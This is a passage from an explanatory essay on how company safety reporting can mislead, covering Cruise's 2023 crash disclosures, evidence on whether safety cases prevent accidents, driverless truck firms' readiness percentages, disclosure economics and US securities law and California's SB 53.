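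Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise showed reporters the shortened video because it was fixated on blaming the human driver who hit the pedestrian first. The video supported the true claim that this driver caused the first impact, but it misrepresented the event as a whole. Insurance Journal also quotes an internal message from Cruise's spokesperson at the time, who wrote, perhaps correctly as a matter of law, that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press.

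California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Better software and new tests could fix the first problem, but the second casts doubt on the company's other reports, including its favourable collision figures, because readers depend on the company for those too.

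The federal penalties in 2024 were for Cruise's reporting, not for how the car had driven. In September, Cruise agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration $1.5 million because its early crash reports had omitted the dragging. In November, it admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### Reading the Cruise inquiry itself

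An administrative law judge at the California Public Utilities Commission directed Cruise to file Quinn Emanuel's report by 30 January 2024. Cruise submitted it early and made it public (Cruise, 2024). The report is 195 pages long, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Many people will have known the inquiry only from headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024), which would have made the company's conduct seem much less serious than it turned out to be. The headline reflects a real finding, but the lawyers also criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach to its disclosure obligations", and ten months later Cruise admitted submitting a false report.

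Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, had read five news stories about it and suspected that four were written by people who had not read the report itself. He says he skimmed it at first, but his suspicion is a good reason to check a press summary against the original.

The lawyers were working for the companies they were investigating, so their criticism is more convincing than their finding that nobody intended to deceive, which a client is more likely to welcome. The Slack messages and meeting records in the report are stronger evidence than either conclusion, since readers can interpret them for themselves.

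### Why inquiries can't give a failure rate

Haddon-Cave and Quinn Emanuel examined these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so their findings show how reported safety work can fail but not how often it does.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 systems, 1,800 have sound safety cases and 200 have poor ones. One in 200 of the systems with sound safety cases and one in 20 of those with poor ones have a major accident, which makes nine accidents in the first group and ten in the second. Investigators who looked into all 19 would find a poor safety case in more than half of them, even though only a tenth of all the safety cases are poor. They would not see the 190 poor safety cases that have not yet led to an accident.

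Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. The explosion made H73 obviously the most important hazard on the list, but until then the project team had many others to consider. This doesn't excuse an adviser who had read none of the reports, but it makes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a proper safety case would have prevented the accident less certain than his findings about what people did.

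### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Haddon-Cave still advised the ministry to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. Senior executives told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that they had been surprised at how much their employees contributed to their safety cases. These are experienced people's opinions, however, and measuring the effect of safety cases on accidents is much harder.

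The offshore oil record in British waters is only weak evidence that safety cases work. Britain introduced its offshore safety case rules after the Piper Alpha disaster, and there has not been another platform disaster on that scale there in the 30 years or so since. But such disasters were rare before the rules too. If they would have happened once every 20 years on average without the rules, there would still be about a 22 percent chance of seeing none in 30 years.

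The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, began studying the question early, in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) later assessed how far the offshore rules had achieved their objectives. The Health and Safety Executive's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations* compared railway practice under the rules with practice before they began in 1994.

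These comparisons cannot easily separate the effect of a safety case from the effects of other changes. Oil companies had other reasons to be more careful after Piper Alpha. Britain was privatising its railways when the railway rules came in, so new companies were taking over the trains and tracks. A regulator that evaluates its own rules has a stake in the result, though it also has better access to the companies than most researchers.

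Leveson has argued that the evidence counts against safety cases, because some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, called this a "bold statement" in his review of Leveson's paper. He had earlier assessed the method's successes and failures in *Safety Cases* (2002), while working on offshore safety for the Australian government.

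Leveson's comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because governments tend to require them in industries that are already dangerous. Offshore oil drilling would probably have a higher accident rate than most work, whatever the rules. A fairer test would compare offshore platforms that have safety cases with similar ones that don't, over enough years for serious accidents to occur in both groups.

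The closest parallel to driverless trucks in Texas may be the safety cases that drilling companies write when no regulator requires them. Three decades after Piper Alpha, Ali studied these cases in *The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry* (2019). His starting point was that nobody had yet established whether safety cases were effective, and that they did not appear to have passed a cost-benefit analysis.

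## When safety reporting becomes marketing

A company can recover some of the cost of writing a safety case that no regulator requires by publicising it. Aurora, Kodiak and PlusAI publish their completion percentages mainly where investors will see them, in shareholder letters, results calls and press releases. On 31 July 2025, PlusAI (2025) introduced its Safety Case Readiness figure and two other measures, and said it would report them regularly as it "transitions to a public company". Kodiak's shares began trading on Nasdaq that September. When it released its first results as a listed company in November, Kodiak (2025) reported "meaningful progress" on its long-haul safety case but gave no percentage. Kodiak (2026) included a figure of 84 percent in its next quarterly results, in March 2026.

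When Kodiak (2026) announced that its measure had reached 86 percent at the end of April, it also said it was raising $100 million from private investors. Kodiak had $90.2 million at the end of March, after a quarter with free cash flow of negative $35 million. At that rate it would have run out of money in November, before the planned launch. Revenue for the quarter was $1.8 million, so the new investors were paying mostly for a future business, and progress toward launch was among the most important things for them to know.

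That doesn't make the figure false, but investors and other road users need different information. The percentage gives investors some idea of when the trucks will start earning money, while someone driving next to a truck would rather know what the remaining 14 percent covers.

### A headline and its disclaimer

Kodiak AI announced in the headline of its September 2026 release that it was on track to launch by the end of the year and that its safety case readiness had reached 93 percent. Chief executive Don Burnette said the company knew "exactly what stands between us and driver-out long-haul operations", but Kodiak did not publish a list of what remained. Further down, it warned investors not to rely on its forecasts as "a guarantee, an assurance, a prediction". The risks it named included "flaws or errors in Kodiak's solutions" and its ability to raise capital.

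Nearly every listed American company attaches a warning like this to its announcements, so it isn't an admission that the launch was in trouble. But few people outside finance read that far. Heavy Duty Trucking gave its trade readers a simpler version, reporting that Kodiak said its safety case was "93% complete". Kodiak's own term was "materially complete". By December, the Chinese financial site CFi.CN was calling the Autonomy Readiness Measure a "safety readiness" indicator. Nobody had lied, but a figure that started as Kodiak's judgement of its own paperwork now sounded like a measurement of how safe the truck was.

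Aurora used a similar disclaimer when it announced its 2025 safety report. Aurora wrote that it was "committed to closing its safety case" before launching. At the end of the announcement, it classed all statements that were not historical fact as forward-looking and called them "neither promises nor guarantees". Aurora says it kept the commitment, but anyone trying to enforce it would have had to contend with that disclaimer.

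Safety reporting also helps win customers. In May 2026, Kodiak (2026) announced that it was hauling freight for Roehl Transport, whose chief executive called Kodiak's "safety-first approach" a key factor in the decision. The announcement mentions the safety case, the score of 98 from Nauto, and the statistic that driver error caused more than 85 percent of American truck crashes. That statistic could easily lead a customer to conclude that driverless trucks would prevent most of those crashes. But a computer that doesn't get drunk or tired can still misjudge another driver's speed, and a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested that autonomous vehicles might prevent only around a third of all crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics details safety profile of self-driving technology*.

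### Voluntary self-assessments

Since 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has invited companies to submit voluntary self-assessments, which are meant to cover 12 subjects. Twenty companies had submitted one by June 2020, according to FreightWaves. Safety campaigners have long complained that these reports read like brochures.

The best-known criticism came after an Uber test car, with a safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in November 2019. It recommended that the highway safety agency require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and that the agency evaluate whether each company's plans included adequate safeguards. Neither recommendation has become a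 federal requirement. The second was more valuable because a company can satisfy a publishing requirement with a brochure, but it would have to answer an evaluator's questions.

In its first self-assessment, Kodiak (2020) wrote that it had a responsibility to communicate clearly, "without resorting to marketing speak". In a letter accompanying the 49-page report, the founders promised to explain how they would prove "mathematically and in plain English" that their trucks were safe without a driver. Burnette told FreightWaves that Kodiak would not deploy its technology until it could "comprehensively demonstrate" that it was safer than an average human truck driver.

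Kodiak updated its safety report for the first time on 1 December 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* is a good comparison because it also came out shortly before a launch, with Aurora's safety case almost closed. The table gives a rough count for each company. A claim counts as checkable if an outsider could test it from public records, by asking a named third party or by watching the trucks. CFi.CN's summary is short, and Kodiak's full report may contain more.

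| | Aurora's 2025 report | Kodiak's 2026 report, as CFi.CN summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | About ten, mostly on the organisation and the truck's operating limits | About five, mostly on customers, fleet size and launch plans |
| Numerical thresholds for acceptable driving | None | None |
| Adverse test results | None | None |
| Open problems | Two: icy roads and driverless operation in bad weather | None named, though 99 percent implies that some work remained |

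Aurora wrote that it would have "established an acceptable level of performance" by the time of any launch, but did not say what that level was. Waymo (2025) went further by publishing the twelve criteria it uses to judge whether its system is ready for the road. Readers can see from criteria what a company measures, but to judge how strict it is, they also need to know what result counts as a pass.

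Aurora's report is most candid about encounters with people lying on the road. Aurora explains that these are rare, marks one kind on a chart as never observed on public roads, and says it collects the missing data on test tracks. Readers had good reason to ask about such encounters after the Cruise crash, and they can now ask the better question of how well the truck did in those tests.

Other parts of the report could mislead a careful reader. Aurora listed the conditions in which it expected its trucks to drive themselves "at launch and as we progress our technology in 2025". The list includes night, light to medium rain, and roads in New Mexico and Arizona, but the safety case that Aurora closed for the launch covered only daytime driving in clear weather on one Texas route. Someone who took the list as a description of the launch would have been wrong about those three items. Aurora's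 wording allowed for a narrower launch, because some conditions could come later in the year or apply only to trucks with an operator on board. Aurora separately noted that driverless trips in bad weather would come later.

Aurora's report also names an outside auditor, the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD. The auditors spent two months examining Aurora's safety management system, meaning its processes for handling risk. They read documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. Aurora says they concluded that its team "goes above and beyond industry guidance", and it mentions no weaknesses that they found. The audit is decent evidence about how Aurora is run, but it doesn't show that the truck brakes in time.

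### Kodiak's mathematical case

Kodiak has explained in more detail how it calculates risk. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes a method that considers how often a truck meets a situation, how likely a collision is in that situation, and how severe it would be. Kodiak compares the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers. The method sensibly counts missing evidence against the truck, whereas a completion percentage can do the reverse.

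Smith promises "Hard numbers, not gut feelings" but doesn't publish the collision rates, the human benchmarks or the margin between them. Those figures would show whether Kodiak has met the standard Burnette set in 2020. Kodiak has had driverless trucks working in the Permian Basin since December 2024, so it presumably had some version of the comparison before then.

Smith does disclose one failure. In simulations of the Permian Basin operation, Kodiak's BreakPoint system revealed that the truck could misjudge the speed of a stalled vehicle in the road. Smith says Kodiak addressed the problem, and estimates that real trucks would have had to drive tens of thousands of miles to encounter it once.

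Smith offers this as proof of how quickly BreakPoint finds rare failures, but one failure in tens of thousands of miles is not very rare for a fleet. Kodiak's trucks had completed more than 40,000 hours of paid driverless work by the end of June 2026. If they averaged ten miles an hour, they covered more than 400,000 miles. A failure that occurs once every 50,000 miles would have happened about eight times if Kodiak hadn't fixed it. Most of those misjudgements might have been harmless, since a slow truck has time to correct itself. Even so, this disclosure is more informative than the 99 percent figure.

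### Why silence isn't always bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why companies might reveal bad news even when no law requires it. Suppose 100 companies sell products with safety scores from 1 to 100, and customers can verify any score a company publishes. If no company publishes, customers assume that each score is about 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then realise that the remaining companies average about 25, which gives a company with a score of 40 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the company with the lowest score has nothing to gain, so nearly every company publishes and customers can safely treat silence as bad news.

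The reasoning depends on customers being able to verify the scores. If they can't, a company that scores 20 can claim 90, customers learn to ignore such claims, and a company that really scores 90 gains little by saying so. The public can't check completion percentages, but an auditor with access could, and so could a court after something had gone wrong.

A second difficulty is that companies can choose which results to publish. Suppose each company has three unrelated scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and publishes only its best. The published scores will average 75, although all the scores together average 50. Customers could correct for this if they knew about the other two, but they usually don't know what a company measures internally.

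PlusAI's first announcement shows how much the choice of metric matters. In the first half of 2025, its trucks drove 98 percent of their miles on a test route without human intervention, but completed only 76 percent of their trips that way. The first figure makes the system sound almost finished, even though about one trip in four needed help. To its credit, PlusAI published both figures, and it set a launch target of more than 90 percent for the less flattering one.

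A company can also choose which miles to count. In October 2026 Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The total left out miles with a safety monitor on board, which is defensible because a monitor may prevent crashes that the software would have caused. The total also left out prototypes with test drivers, which had two injury crashes in September. AutoGuide used AI to write the article before editing it, so the details are worth checking against the federal crash data.

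By the 3/n rule used earlier, Tesla's record implies a true rate that is probably below one injury crash per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in Waymo's cities. But AutoGuide notes that Tesla keeps its driverless cars on slow streets and in parking lots, where injuries are uncommon whoever is driving. A fair comparison would use human drivers in the same places.

Companies can also have innocent reasons for silence. Aurora published no percentage for its second safety case in May 2026. Investors following Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning would have expected the worst, but the launch went ahead in July. Aurora may have thought the figure was no longer worth publishing, or that publishing it would reveal too much to competitors. The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that outsiders can't treat silence as bad news if they aren't sure the company has anything to disclose.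 Most driverless vehicle companies have never published a completion percentage, and a reader can't tell whether they are hiding a low one or don't calculate one.

### Pressure to close claims

Publishing a percentage and a launch date can also affect the work itself. In the 1970s the social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to distort it and the process it is supposed to measure.

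Kodiak had reached 99 percent by the end of October 2026 and intended to launch by the end of December. One of the unfinished tasks was verifying the truck's backup control system. If the engineer reviewing this work wanted another month of tests in mid-December, a private project would only lose a month, but Kodiak would also miss a public deadline, disappoint IKEA and perhaps get a lower price for its next share sale. Many employees of young technology companies are also paid partly in shares. The reviewer could still refuse to approve the work, but would have to explain the refusal to many more people. A definition based on "materially complete" evidence makes it easy to avoid the delay, because someone can decide that the last tests are minor.

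This example is hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anyone at Kodiak, Aurora or PlusAI has closed a claim early. Publicity can also help a cautious reviewer. Aurora and Kodiak have both said they won't launch until the safety case is finished, and the reviewer can hold managers to that. But the promise doesn't protect against pressure to call the work finished.

Aurora says it forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a safety concern, asks about safety in its yearly employee survey, and lets any employee raise a problem that could ground the test fleet. It doesn't say how many concerns employees reported or how often it grounded the trucks. TÜV SÜD's interviews with randomly chosen employees were probably a better test of these policies than Aurora's description of them. But the two-month audit began in June 2024 and ended before the pressure to finish was greatest. Aurora's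 safety case was at 97 percent that October, and the company closed the last claims the following April.

### What the law can punish

Companies can reasonably reply that a published series of figures exposes delays that would otherwise stay hidden, as Aurora's did during its slow final year. They can add that a listed company takes a legal risk if it publishes a false figure.

American securities law forbids false statements about material facts, and statements that mislead by leaving out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. Investors who sue for fraud must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Kodiak's September release contains several kinds of statement, and a court would probably treat them differently.

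| Statement | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Thirty-five trucks were operating with nobody in the cab | A fact that investors could prove false from records |
| The readiness measure had reached 93 percent | A present fact that includes a judgement about what is "materially complete" |
| Kodiak expected to complete the safety case before the end of the year | A forecast, which the law largely protects |
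| Kodiak applies "safety engineering rigor on the parts that matter most" | Praise too vague for an investor to rely on |

A 1995 law, which Kodiak cited in its November 2025 results, protects companies that make forecasts. A company is generally protected if it labels a forecast as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Investors who sued Kodiak only because it missed its launch date would have little chance of winning.

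The 93 percent figure is more open to legal challenge, because the law doesn't protect a statement about the present as a forecast. To the extent that the figure is an opinion, it can be misleading under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare* if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. A company might violate this standard if it published 93 percent after its safety director had objected in writing that the true figure was 85. Investors would have difficulty discovering the objection, though, because in these cases they normally can't demand internal documents until a judge allows the suit to proceed.

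The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud. A company whose percentage has stalled can therefore usually stop publishing it, as long as doing so does not make its other statements misleading.

The law thus gives companies a reason to be vague and claim "meaningful progress," which is almost impossible to prove false, rather than "93 percent," which someone might disprove. A company that publishes a precise figure and defines it takes on more legal risk than one that praises its own safety culture, and it deserves some credit from readers for that.

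Investors have used these laws against driverless vehicle companies. In December 2023, General Motors shareholders sued over Cruise, alleging that the companies had overstated what its cars could do and how safe they were. TuSimple, a driverless truck developer that had filed a voluntary self-assessment by 2020, later agreed to pay $189 million to settle a suit in which shareholders accused it of misleading them about safety, among other things. An allegation or a settlement doesn't establish that a company lied. TuSimple's settlement was far larger than the $2 million in total that Cruise agreed to pay over its false crash reports, so shareholder suits can cost a company more than action by regulators.

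Investors' lawsuits threaten a company only after its share price has fallen, and any money recovered goes to the investors. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged could not have claimed for her injuries under securities law. Securities law also does not help when a misleading statement concerns a small part of a very large company, since investors may not care about it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

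SB 53 has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic claimed that the risk from automated research was "very low", and METR thought this was probably true but not supported by the published evidence. The exception would probably cover a developer that believes such a claim and has some basis for it, so the law punishes deception more readily than weak argument. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition would usually exclude a truck company, as well as a developer that exaggerates how honest its model is with ordinary users.

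### Signs a reader can check

Since the law gives companies so much leeway, readers have to do some of the checking themselves. The easiest check is whether a measure's definition stays the same from one announcement to the next. If a company changes what it counts, it should recalculate the old figures so that an improvement in the counting method doesn't look like progress on the truck.

A reader should look for how many claims are still open and what they cover. When Kodiak was at 99 percent, Burnette named three areas of unfinished work, which was useful, but he didn't say how many claims were open in each. "Four open claims, all on backup braking" would take one line in a press release and wouldn't help a competitor much.

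Reopened claims are a good sign, although they may not look like one. If a company has published its percentage for two years without mentioning a reopened claim, someone should ask whether its engineers reopen any.

Adverse evidence is useful when it is specific enough to embarrass the company. Examples are the stalled vehicle that Kodiak's software misjudged and Aurora's admission that a software problem lowered its trucks' performance in late 2024. A statement like "We learn from every mile" is too vague to count. Adverse evidence is more useful still if the company says what it changed afterwards and how it tested the change.

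If a company cites an outside assessor, readers should be able to find out who the assessor is, what it examined and when, and preferably read its report. Aurora gives the first three for TÜV SÜD. A reader who knows that the audit covered company processes in summer 2024 won't mistake it for approval of the truck that launched the following spring.

Finally, a reader can look for corrections. Any company that publishes safety figures for several years will get something wrong, and the correction should appear where the original claim did. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statements about the employee survey in Anthropic's Risk Report, and readers can compare versions of the report to see whether it did.
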